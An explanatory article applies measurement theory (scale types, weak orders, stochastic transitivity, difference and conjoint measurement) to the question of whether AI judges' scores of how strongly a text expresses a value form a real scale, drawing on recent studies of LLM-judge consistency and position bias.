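# Do judgments of how strongly an AI output expresses a value form a real scale?

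## What does a value-intensity score claim to measure?

A value-intensity score is a number that represents a judge's view of how strongly a text supports or opposes a stated value, such as fairness, tradition or benevolence. The judge can be a person, but in current research it is often a large language model following written instructions. Researchers mainly score the answers of AI assistants, because advice on pay, family or politics tends to favour some values over others even when nobody names a value. They average and subtract the scores, use them to compare models, and use them as targets when trying to make a model express a value more or less strongly.

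Arithmetic on scores can produce claims that the scores don't support. The number 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The philosophy encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* gives this example and another that is closer to value-intensity scores. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7. Psychologists have argued about such cases since the nineteenth century, but according to Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, people who evaluate AI systems rarely engage with measurement theory.

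### What the judge scores

The judge scores how strongly one text expresses a value. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a model's values as a latent, stable preference structure that shows in its judgments across many contexts. They estimated that structure by putting 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. A score for a single answer cannot measure it. For example, a model may write a warm, benevolent letter simply because the user asked for one.

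Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, scored the values that human and AI-written debates appeal to, but explicitly declined to infer from the text what the model or the human debaters believe. Different mechanisms can also produce the same words. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared answers that models gave with no special instruction to answers they gave after reading a profile such as "You value Stimulation", and found that the two rely on partly shared and partly separate internal mechanisms. A judge who sees only the finished text cannot tell which mechanism produced it.

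The score is also meant to measure more than a count of keywords. Han and colleagues instruct their AI judge to look for intent, actions and attitudes, and not to rely on phrases that announce a value. Under the stricter prompt in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a text that names a value without recommending anything that reflects it should usually get a 1 or a 2 out of 6.

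Most of these studies take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory has ten broad human goals, including security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. A more detailed version has nineteen. Fairness comes from moral foundations theory, which Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) used alongside Schwartz's theory in *VALUEFLOW*. They also had several language models rate the same texts from -10 to +10, and the highest and lowest ratings of a text were 7.1 points apart on average. The definition includes the words "as a judge sees it" because judges can disagree this much.

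### Formats and uses

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of the use of AI judges by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), explains that these judges can assess items one at a time, in pairs, or in longer lists. Work on value intensity uses all three formats.

A judge scoring one item at a time picks a label or a number. Han and colleagues offer five labels: "Strongly Opposes", "Somewhat Opposes", "Neutral", "Somewhat Aligns" and "Strongly Aligns". Direct ratings use a number on a fixed scale instead. Li and colleagues use 0 to 1, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* uses 1 to 6, and Kim and colleagues tested -10 to +10, where the ends mean strong opposition and strong support. On the 1 to 6 scale, the bottom label is "not like this concept at all", so a text that ignores fairness and a text that attacks it can both score 1, while a scale with negative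 numbers gives them different scores.

In a paired comparison, the judge reads two texts and says which expresses the value more strongly. Han and colleagues allow the answers A, B or tie, and ask for a winner only when the difference is clear and meaningful. Kim and colleagues also build their database of scored texts mainly from paired comparisons. They then rank each new answer among five anchor texts whose scores are already fixed, and a statistical model turns those rankings into numbers from -10 to +10. So a "+6" may be a number that a judge wrote down or the output of a model fitted to many choices, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

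Researchers often seem to choose the range out of habit. Chehbouni and colleagues followed one criterion, the fluency of news summaries, through several papers that used the same benchmark. The original human raters used a 1 to 5 scale, while later AI judges used 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. Anyone who compares these results has to assume how the steps of one scale correspond to the steps of another.

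Researchers use the scores in different ways. Han and colleagues use the labels to separate answers that express a value from those that do not. They then compute the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups, and add that difference to the activity to push the model towards the value. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* treats an answer's nineteen ratings as a profile and compares it with a user's profile. Li and colleagues divide each value's score by the total for all ten values, which gives each value a share of the argument.

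To compare models, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, had GPT-4o score the answers of ten models from 1 to 6 for similarity to a value, and from -2 to +2 for endorsing or criticising it. They subtracted each model's own mean from its similarity scores to remove differences in expressive style, then subtracted the scores on an abstract questionnaire from the scores in concrete dilemmas. On average over the models, Benevolence scored 0.64 higher in the dilemmas than on the questionnaire, and Conformity scored 0.99 lower. Kim and colleagues also test steering by asking a model to express a value at one of four target levels, -2, -1, +1 or +2. They report the gain, which is the score of the steered answer minus the score of the default one.

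### Four answers about a bonus

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to share a bonus among colleagues who worked unequal hours, and the assistant drafts four answers. Answer A proposes shares in proportion to hours, with a calculation everyone can see and a way to contest it. B proposes only the proportional shares. C proposes equal shares because that is quicker. D lets the manager divide the bonus according to mood. A judge rates the answers for fairness on a 0 to 10 scale and gives A an 8, B a 6, C a 4 and D a 2. These scores reflect one judge's view, and another judge might well rate C higher.

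As numbers, 8 and 6 are as far apart as 4 and 2, and 8 is twice 4. It is much less obvious that the answers being scored have matching properties. One way to see why this matters is to relabel the scores and check which of these properties remain.

| Relabelling | A | B | C | D | Gap A-B | Gap C-D | A divided by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score x | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
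| Square, x² | 64 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 28 | 12 | 4 |
| 2x - 10 | 6 | 2 | -2 | -6 | 4 | 4 | -3 |
| 10x | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

Squaring the four answers keeps their order but makes the gaps between them unequal. Relabelling each answer x as 2x - 10 keeps the gaps equal but changes the ratios. For example, 8 is twice 4, but the two become 6 and -2. This relabelling is the natural way to convert a 0 to 10 scale to one from -10 to +10. Multiplying by 10 preserves the order, the equal gaps and the ratios.

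A relabelling that loses nothing the scale represents is an admissible transformation, and the types of scale differ in which transformations they admit.

- An ordinal scale carries order only. Any order-preserving function will do, squaring included (for scores that are not negative). The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is the usual example.
- An interval scale carries order and the comparison of gaps. It admits ax + b with a above 0, so both the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Celsius becomes Fahrenheit in this way, with a = 9/5 and b = 32.
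- A ratio scale has a fixed zero and admits only ax with a above 0, as when 2.54 converts inches to centimetres.

The fewer relabellings a scale admits, the more its numbers say.

### Where the scale types come from

The names come from the psychologist Stevens (1946), who wrote *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* in response to a long dispute. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation. It used a loudness scale that Stevens had helped to build as its test case, and its 19 members never agreed. The physicist and philosopher Norman Campbell held that all measurement depends on some way of combining things, such as laying rods end to end or piling weights into one pan, and that psychology has no such method. Value intensity seems to have the same problem, since nobody knows how to combine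 two answers into a third whose fairness is the sum of theirs.

Stevens replied that combining is only one route to a scale. He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things by a rule, and proposed to classify the result by asking how far one can transform the numbers and still have them do their job. If they serve just as well after squaring, he wrote, the scale is "not even an interval scale". (He had a fourth type, the nominal scale, for numbers that are mere names, like those on football shirts.)

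Later theorists kept Stevens's classification but tightened his definition of measurement. *Representational Measurement Theory*, by Luce and Suppes, reports that they agreed with him that psychology can measure without measuring rods or balance pans. But they also agreed with the physicists that a consistent rule for assigning numbers is not enough, and that a numerical scale must rest on observed facts that an experiment could have contradicted. According to Rizza (2025), Adams was already calling this approach "representational", the name it still has, in 1966.

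Measurement theory has two basic problems, representation and uniqueness. The representation problem is whether numbers can mirror the judgments at all. Let f(A) be the number that answer A receives. For the relation "expresses fairness at least as strongly as", the numbers mirror the judgments if f(A) is at least f(B) exactly when the judge places A at least as high as B. For a finite set of answers, such numbers exist if and only if the judge can compare every pair and is transitive, meaning that a judge who puts A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also puts A at least as high as C. To find the numbers, give each answer the count of answers, itself included, that it equals or beats. If the judge ranks A above B, B above C, and C above D, then A gets 4, B gets 3, C gets 2 and D gets 1.

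Uniqueness concerns which other numbers would represent the judgments equally well. Here 100, 7, 6 and 1 preserve the judge's order as well as 8, 6, 4 and 2 do. *A Hundred Years of Numbers*, a history of measurement theory, counts a function F as admissible for a representation f when applying F to the results of f yields another correct representation. Order judgments alone therefore give an ordinal scale, whatever range the instructions specify. To narrow the admissible functions to the form ax + b, the judgments must also consistently determine how the gaps between outputs compare (the exact axioms come later). A ratio scale also needs a zero that isn't arbitrary.

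### Which claims mean something

A claim about scores is meaningful only if its truth does not change under any admissible transformation of the scale. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* justifies this rule on the grounds that science has little use for observations whose truth depends on the choice of scale. If a claim is true with one set of numbers and false with another, and both sets represent the judgments equally well, the claim describes the numbers rather than the judgments.

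Rescaling an interval scale changes A's score to a·f(A) + b and B's to a·f(B) + b. The gap between them becomes a times the old gap because b cancels in the subtraction, so equal gaps stay equal and a gap twice the size of another stays twice its size. But b does not cancel when one score is divided by another, which is why the ratio of 2 between A and C became -3 in the table above. On a ratio scale, b is fixed at zero, so a cancels and the ratio stays the same.

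A meaningful statement can still be false. For example, "D is fairer than A" passes the test on all three scales but is false on this judge's ratings. The test also doesn't show whether the judge is tracking fairness. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish reliability (whether repeated scoring gives the same result) from validity (whether the score reflects the concept it should), and cite evidence that AI judges conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. If a judge confused fairness with politeness, its scores might still form an interval scale, but they would measure politeness.

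The test shows what each of the uses described earlier assumes about the scale. When Han and colleagues sort answers at a cut-off or count wins, they need only the order of the scores. Comparing the sizes of the gains that Kim and colleagues report requires an interval scale, and so do the shifts in the value-conflict study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues. Subtracting a model's mean removes any constant that all its scores share, the b in ax + b, but doesn't correct unequal steps. The shares that Li and colleagues compute need a true zero. Suppose a passage scores 0.6 for security, 0.2 for tradition and 0 for the other eight values, which gives security a 75% share. Adding 0.2 to only those two scores lowers that share to 67%, and adding it to all ten, as a shift of the zero would, lowers it to about 29%. Shares also assume that all ten values are measured on one common scale. Kim and colleagues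 fit their scores separately for each value and warn against reading them as a single scale across values, so a +5 for fairness and a +5 for tradition need not be equally strong.

The claims below therefore all concern fairness alone. The last one is about averages. It requires equal gaps because relabelling the scores can change which of two models has the higher average, even if the order of the scores stays the same. In some special cases, a weaker assumption is enough.

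| Claim | In terms of the scores | Weakest scale that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| "A is fairer than B" | f(A) > f(B) | Ordinal |
| "The gap A-B equals the gap C-D" | f(A) - f(B) = f(C) - f(D) | Interval |
| "A is twice as fair as C" | f(A) = 2 × f(C) | Ratio |
| "Model X is fairer on average than model Y" | mean of f over X's answers > mean of f over Y's answers | Interval, in general |

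## Do judges put outputs in a consistent order?

Even an ordinal claim such as "A is fairer than B" assumes that the judge can compare every pair of outputs, with ties allowed, and that the comparisons are transitive. A relation with both properties is called a weak order.

Direct ratings always produce a weak order, because numbers can't form a cycle. If a judge gives A an 8, B a 6 and C a 4, the ratings imply that A expresses the value more strongly than C, even if the judge would disagree after reading the two side by side. Testing for a consistent order therefore requires paired comparisons. Even these rarely test whether the judge can compare every pair, because the instructions usually force a choice. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, note that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases,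 or say that they are picking at random.

### When small differences go unnoticed

A weak order also requires ties to be transitive, which judges may not meet when differences are small. Suppose three answers to the bonus question differ only in whether they give colleagues 10, 12 or 14 days to contest the result. A judge may see no difference between 10 and 12 days, or between 12 and 14, and still find 14 days fairer than 10. If tied answers must get equal numbers, all three answers get the same number, which contradicts the judgment that 14 days is fairer than 10.

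In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce introduced the semiorder to describe judgments like these. Each output has a position on a line, and the judge prefers one output to another only if the first is ahead by more than a fixed threshold. With a threshold of three days, the judge misses both two-day gaps but notices the four-day gap. Strict preferences stay transitive because two gaps that each exceed the threshold add up to a gap that also exceeds it. So a single dimension can produce intransitive ties, but not a lasting cycle of strict preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A).

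Newer judges seem to produce mostly the harmless pattern. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six small and mid-sized models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that flipped with the order counted as a tie. The rate of full cycles was 0.0% for every model on both sets of texts. Between 4% and 29% of triples had two ties and one strict preference, as in the example of the 10, 12 and 14 days. The scoring rule helps keep the cycle rate low, because only verdicts that stay the same in both orders can form a cycle.

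### Order in a judge who wavers

A human or AI judge doesn't always give the same verdict on the same pair, so transitivity has to apply to probabilities. Let p(A,B) be the probability that the judge picks A over B, and suppose that p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

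| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | holds | holds |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | holds | fails |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | fails | fails |

The weak condition is enough for an ordinal scale, because the majority verdicts then put the outputs in a single order. The strong condition tests the idea that each output has one latent score, and that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two scores and rises with it. If so, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps A-B and B-C, so the judge should pick A over C at least as reliably as A over B or B over C. In the second row, the judge's choices give an order but violate this prediction.

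Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For every pair among 80 survey answers, they asked it which answer showed more of a trait such as economic knowledge. This is close to judging how strongly an output expresses a value, since the trait has to show in the text. They counted 639 cycles in 82,160 triples. Weak transitivity held in 98.37% of cases, but strong transitivity held in only 80.21%.

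### Cycles from error and position

A judge with a perfectly good order will sometimes produce a cycle by chance. With the probabilities in the first row of the table, a single round of three comparisons gives a cycle 13.5% of the time. If the judge repeats each comparison eleven times, independently, and the majority decides, the figure drops to about 0.3%. (A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.)

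Position bias, a preference for the output shown first or second, is harder to remove. If a judge always picks the first answer shown, and three equally fair answers appear in the pairs A-B, B-C and C-A, the judge will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Repeating the comparisons in the same order reproduces this cycle, but showing each pair in both orders gives each answer one win per pair, so all three pairs are tied.

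In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured these effects on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge decides which of two answers follows a user's instruction better. They compared answers from three models at a time, using four sets of models that ranged from clearly unequal to closely matched. GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair of answers twice in each order. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

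GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the models it compared were clearly unequal and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every combination. These figures include violations involving ties, such as the semiorder pattern. Without the tie band, the rates were 0.25% to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25% to 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the weaker judge no longer looks less consistent. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as favoring long answers, give GPT-3.5-Turbo a transitive order that has little to do with quality.

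The order in which outputs were shown accounted for most of the violations. On over 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the order was swapped. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the closely matched models, its verdicts were all stable on 217 instructions. Only one of these contained a violation, compared with 67 of the remaining instructions. Judging each pair in both orders, rather than in one random order, cut GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%. It slightly increased violations for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose opposite verdicts often cancelled out into ties. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering reduced its position bias, but its violations on the closely matched models rose from 68 to 153.

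Xu and colleagues attribute the violations that position can't explain to the judge's own criteria, which may lead it to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when the answers are close, but one case in 217 is weak evidence for that.

The study concerns how well an answer follows instructions, so its rates may not hold for values such as fairness or tradition. The effect of position should carry over, as should the greater risk of inconsistency when outputs are nearly equal. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single baseline model, using each of the 20 as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. Value scores that depend on comparisons with a few anchor texts, as in VALUEFLOW, may be similarly sensitive to the choice of anchors.

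### Cycles from a value with several parts

People use "fair" for several things. Consider three more answers about the bonus:

- X gives everyone an equal share, and the manager asks for comments before deciding.
- Y divides the bonus in proportion to hours, and the manager decides alone.
- Z gives the whole bonus to whoever worked the most hours, if the colleagues approve this in a vote.

| Part of fairness | Best | Middle | Worst |
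|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | X | Y | Z |
| Reward for work | Y | Z | X |
| A say in the decision | Z | X | Y |

Each row is a consistent order. Now suppose the judge prefers whichever answer wins on more of the three parts. X beats Y on equality and on having a say. Y beats Z on equality and on reward for work. Z beats X on reward for work and on having a say. The result is a cycle, although the judge has made no mistake on any part. (With only the first two parts the judge would sometimes face a one-all draw, but never a cycle.)

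More data won't remove this cycle. A judge who always applies the majority rule will give the same three verdicts every time. For a judge who instead thinks of one part at random in each comparison, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each with probability 2/3. These probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity, and repeating the comparisons only estimates them more precisely.

A judge can still put answers in a consistent order when a value has several parts. If the judge scores each answer on equality, reward and having a say, and adds the scores using fixed weights, each answer gets one total. Ranking answers by their totals can't produce a cycle, where A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. The assumption of one dimension is about how the judge combines the parts, and it fails when different parts decide different comparisons.

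### Tests with moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, come closest to testing this on values. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for example a boy setting traps to kill stray cats or a man blocking his wife from leaving home. The violations came in sets of seven, one for each principle, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care, which makes 21 pairs per set. There were 60 sets in total, covering six levels of severity, two presentation orders and five models. They read the choice probabilities directly from the models' outputs, so there was no sampling error.

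Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets. That is far better than chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of strict choices among seven items are transitive. But the model decided every pair with a probability of at least 0.9 in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or whether there was one at all, in 26 of 30 cases. In one, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in one order and the second least bad in the other.

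The task is probably harder than judging how strongly an output expresses a value, because the judge has to weigh different values against each other. The models also answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would help.

When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models showed a clear and nearly identical order, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest, but none of the individual sets had that order. A clear order in average scores is therefore weak evidence that the individual judgments were orderly.

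### Noise, or more than one dimension?

Many researchers treat cycles as errors to smooth out. *Who can we trust?* (2026), for example, combines several AI judges and estimates how reliable each one's comparisons are. This approach is reasonable when cycles are rare and the outputs are close. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, although a third to a half of the documents had at least one. Removing all cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible didn't consistently improve agreement with human rankings, which Gupta and Kumar take as a sign of scattered noise. Cycle rates differ a lot between judges, though. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

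Chawla and colleagues argue that inconsistent judgments are not just noise around a single ordering. Seven models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. Violations of strong transitivity were larger than such noise would produce, even with the wording and the order of presentation held fixed. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five separate orderings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a model with one ordering, and often better. In the human data on the car dilemmas, the largest component (59%) favored sparing children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favored sparing doctors and executives.

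This is serious evidence against the judge having a single ordering, but what it judges may still have only one dimension. Several models' judgments of city populations took more than one ordering to describe, even though population is a single quantity. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, put Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, apparently because it held conflicting information. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't separate several orderings from errors that are correlated across items. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of consistent rankings, so several coherent orderings don't explain everything either.

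One proposed diagnostic is how the cycle rate changes as the number of items grows. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rate falls towards zero if the items are equally spaced on one scale and the judge's noise depends only on the distance between them. When three small models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by priority, the rate stayed roughly constant. But in the proof each new item extends the scale, so most pairs become easy to judge, whereas the experiment drew random subsets of the same people. A random subset has the same expected cycle rate as the full set whatever causes the cycles, so the constant rate doesn't count against a single scale.

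Better evidence would come from repeating every comparison many times in both orders. Cycles caused by random error or position should then disappear or turn into ties, and they should involve close pairs. Consistent with this, Brocai and Becker found that on the readability task, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict after the order was swapped in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. If a judge decides all three pairs in a cycle almost unanimously in both orders, independent errors can't plausibly explain the cycle.

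To find out whether such a cycle comes from the value itself, researchers would also have to ask the judge about the value's parts. For fairness, the same judge could compare the same answers on equality, on reward for work and on having a say. If each part gives a stable order and the three orders together predict which answers cycle on overall fairness, then the parts really do conflict, and separate scores for them would represent the judgments better than a single fairness score. If judgments of the parts cycle just as much, the problem is more likely to be the judge. None of the experiments described here ran this test on judgments of how strongly texts express a value.

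## What would show that the gaps between scores are equal?

Suppose a judge consistently ranks the four answers about the bonus A, B, C, D, from most to least fair. This ranking is enough to compare some of the gaps. For example, the gap A-D contains the gap A-B, so it is larger under any scores that keep the order. The four answers have six gaps, which form 15 pairs, and in nine of those pairs one gap contains the other. The ranking doesn't determine how the gaps compare in the other six pairs, which include A-B and C-D. If those two gaps were equal, squaring the scores could make them unequal without changing the ranking. A ranking of a few texts alone therefore can't show that the scores form an interval scale.

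### Why lengths are easier than texts

With lengths, the extra evidence comes from laying rods end to end. Balzer (1992), in *The Structuralist View of Measurement*, credits the mathematician Otto Hölder with the first mathematically sound proof, in 1901, that observations of this kind justify numbers. Let a∘b stand for rod a with rod b laid after it. The aim is to give each rod a number f that keeps the order of the lengths and also adds up, so that f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b). Luce and Suppes list the conditions in modern form:

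- Commutativity and associativity: the order and grouping in which someone lays out the rods make no difference to the total length.
- Monotonicity: a is at least as long as b exactly when a∘c is at least as long as b∘c.
- Positivity: a∘a is longer than a.
- Solvability: if a is longer than b, there is a rod c so short that a is still longer than b∘c.
- The Archimedean axiom: enough copies of a, laid end to end, will match or exceed any rod b.

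We then get the numbers by counting copies of a short rod. If ten copies match b and five match c, then b is twice as long as c. This ratio is the same whatever number we assign to the short rod, so length has a ratio scale.

Fairness doesn't add up when someone combines two texts in the obvious way, by pasting one after the other. An answer pasted after itself gives the same advice twice, and few judges would call it fairer, so positivity fails. Pasting A (proportional shares and a way to contest them) before D (the manager's mood decides) produces contradictory advice, which a judge would probably place somewhere between the two. Temperature behaves similarly, since equal amounts of water at 40 and 20 degrees Celsius mix to about 30 degrees, not 60.

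Measurement is still possible if judges average in this way. Luce and Suppes describe structures in which the value of a combination is a weighted average of the values of its parts. These structures require bisymmetry instead of associativity, meaning that (x∘y)∘(u∘v) ties with (x∘u)∘(y∘v). Weighted averages are preserved when every score is multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same amount, so this leads to an interval scale. But a judge would have to average the parts consistently, even when the combined text contradicts itself, and there is little reason to expect that. Two other methods avoid joining texts.

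### Comparing gaps directly

A researcher can ask the judge about gaps: does A exceed B in fairness by more than C exceeds D? Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out the conditions that the answers must meet in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Write ab ≿ cd when the judge finds that a exceeds b by at least as much as c exceeds d, and ab ~ cd when the two gaps seem equal. The goal is a score f such that ab ≿ cd exactly when f(a) - f(b) ≥ f(c) - f(d). The axioms are:

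- Weak order: the judge can compare any two gaps, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Reversal: if ab ≿ cd, then dc ≿ ba. (Turning a gap around changes its sign.)
- Joining: if ab ≿ a'b' and bc ≿ b'c', then ac ≿ a'c'.
- Solvability: if ab ≿ cd and the gap cd isn't negative, there are texts x and y such that ax ~ cd and yb ~ cd.
- The Archimedean axiom: a series of equal steps, each larger than zero, can't continue for ever between two texts.

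The joining axiom combines gaps the way laying rods end to end combines lengths. The gaps ab and bc meet at b, so together they make up the gap ac. The axiom must hold if the scores exist. Written as scores, its two conditions are f(a) - f(b) ≥ f(a') - f(b') and f(b) - f(c) ≥ f(b') - f(c'). Adding them cancels f(b) on the left and f(b') on the right, leaving the axiom's conclusion, f(a) - f(c) ≥ f(a') - f(c').

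Consider two judges who both rank the answers A, B, C, D. Each also ranks the six gaps between them:

| Size of gap | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | A-D | A-D |
| 2nd | A-C | B-D |
| 3rd | B-D | A-C |
| 4th | A-B | A-B |
| 5th | B-C | B-C |
| Smallest | C-D | C-D |

The first judge passes, because scores of 9, 5, 2 and 0 give gaps of 9, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2, in the order the judge reported. The second judge ranks A-B above B-C, and B-C above C-D. By the joining axiom, A-C should then be at least as large as B-D, but this judge ranks B-D above A-C. No scores can fit these rankings. A-C and B-D both contain B-C, so B-D can be larger only if C-D is larger than A-B, and the judge ranked A-B above C-D. Both judges put the answers in the same order and rank every gap above the gaps it contains, so no test of order would distinguish them.

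If all five axioms hold, the scores form an interval scale. To see why, take texts E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, separated by equal steps. Any other set of scores g that represents the same judgments must also make these steps equal, so g(Eₙ) = g(E₀) + n × (g(E₁) - g(E₀)). Only the zero (the score of E₀) and the unit (the size of one step) can be chosen freely. A series with smaller steps narrows down the score of a text that falls between two of these.

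A small set of texts can't meet the solvability axiom, because it won't contain a text at every position the axiom requires. A judge who only ranks the gaps therefore narrows the scores down without fixing them. The first judge's ranking fits scores of 9, 5, 2 and 0, but it also fits 11, 6, 2 and 0. The gap A-B is twice the gap C-D in the first set of scores and two and a half times in the second. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) examines how many judgments of equality it takes to fix the scores of a finite set. Four answers have three neighbouring gaps, so two judgments are enough if the judge finds that A-B equals B-C and that B-C equals C-D.

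A language model used as a judge may compare two gaps by rating the four texts, subtracting, and reporting which difference is larger. If it gives each text the same rating every time, its answers will automatically satisfy the joining axiom, because differences between fixed numbers always do. The experiment would then show only that the model's ratings are stable. Researchers would need to ask for the comparison without intermediate ratings and put each question in a fresh conversation.

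Some AI judges already give rough judgments of gaps. In *Language Model Council* (2024), language models compared responses to people's emotional dilemmas and, in some conditions, could choose between "A>>B" for a large advantage and "A>B" for a small one. If a judge uses one fixed cut-off between the two labels, "A>>B" and "C>D" together mean that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. A judge that gives "A>>B" and "B>C" should then also give "A>>C", not "A>C". But the study counted verdicts as consistent whenever they favored the same side, even if the judge switched between "A>>B" and "A>B".

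Comparisons of gaps could also connect the scales of different values. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026), a theoretical paper on decisions under uncertainty, applies the theorem of Krantz and colleagues to changes in separate groups, or "cells". If comparisons across cells also satisfy the axioms, all the scales share one unit, although each has its own zero. If a judge could consistently compare gaps in fairness with gaps in tradition, researchers could say which gap was larger, but not whether a text was fairer than it was traditional, because that also requires a common zero.

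### A grid of firmness and cost

Questions about gaps are unusual, and judges may find them hard. Luce and Tukey (1964) and, independently, the economist Gérard Debreu (1960) showed how to get an interval scale from ordinary paired comparisons if the texts vary in two factors at once. According to Luce and Suppes, this method, called additive conjoint measurement, did perhaps more than any other development to persuade psychologists that they could measure without an operation like laying rods end to end.

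Suppose nine answers to the bonus question all recommend letting colleagues contest the shares before payment. They differ in how firmly they recommend it (could, should or must) and in the delay they accept for its sake (none, a week or a month). One of them reads: "You should let colleagues contest the shares, even if this delays payment by a week." A judge compares the nine answers in pairs, and the verdicts put them in order from 1 (expresses fairness least strongly) to 9 (most strongly). Two possible results are:

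| Firmness | Judge P: none | Judge P: week | Judge P: month | Judge Q: none | Judge Q: week | Judge Q: month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Should | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Must | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The test is whether we can give each level of firmness a score f, and each delay a score g, so that the nine sums f + g fall in the same order as the judge's ranking. For Judge P, this works if *could*, *should* and *must* score 0, 3 and 6, and the three delays score 0, 2 and 4. The sums are then 0, 2 and 4 in the top row; 3, 5 and 7 in the middle row; and 6, 8 and 10 in the bottom row. Their order gives the ranks in the table. No such scores exist for Judge Q, although the two tables differ only in that the fourth and sixth answers have swapped places.

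Besides a weak order over the texts, the theory needs four axioms.

**Independence** requires that if "must" expresses fairness more strongly than "should" at one delay, it does so at every delay. Likewise, if one delay expresses fairness more strongly than another at one level of firmness, it does so at every level. Luce and Suppes describe this as a graph of intensity against delay, with one curve for each level of firmness, in which the curves never cross. Both judges in the table satisfy this axiom, but a real judge might not. For example, a month's delay might raise the score when the answer says "could", because accepting the delay looks like commitment, but lower it when the answer says "must", because the judge starts to think about colleagues who have to wait a month for their money.

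**Double cancellation.** Suppose that (should, none) is at least as strong as (could, week), and that (must, week) is at least as strong as (should, month). Then (must, none) must be at least as strong as (could, month). The two conditions, written as sums, are:

f(should) + g(none) ≥ f(could) + g(week)

f(must) + g(week) ≥ f(should) + g(month)

Adding them puts f(should) and g(week) on both sides. Cancelling these two terms leaves:

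f(must) + g(none) ≥ f(could) + g(month)

Under the axiom, if the step from "could" to "should" is worth at least as much as a week's delay, and the step from "should" to "must" is worth at least as much as extending the delay from a week to a month, then both steps together are worth at least as much as a month's delay. Judge Q ranks (should, none) 3rd and (could, week) 2nd, and ranks (must, week) 8th and (should, month) 7th (higher numbers are stronger), so both conditions hold. But it ranks (must, none) 4th and (could, month) 6th, which breaks the axiom.

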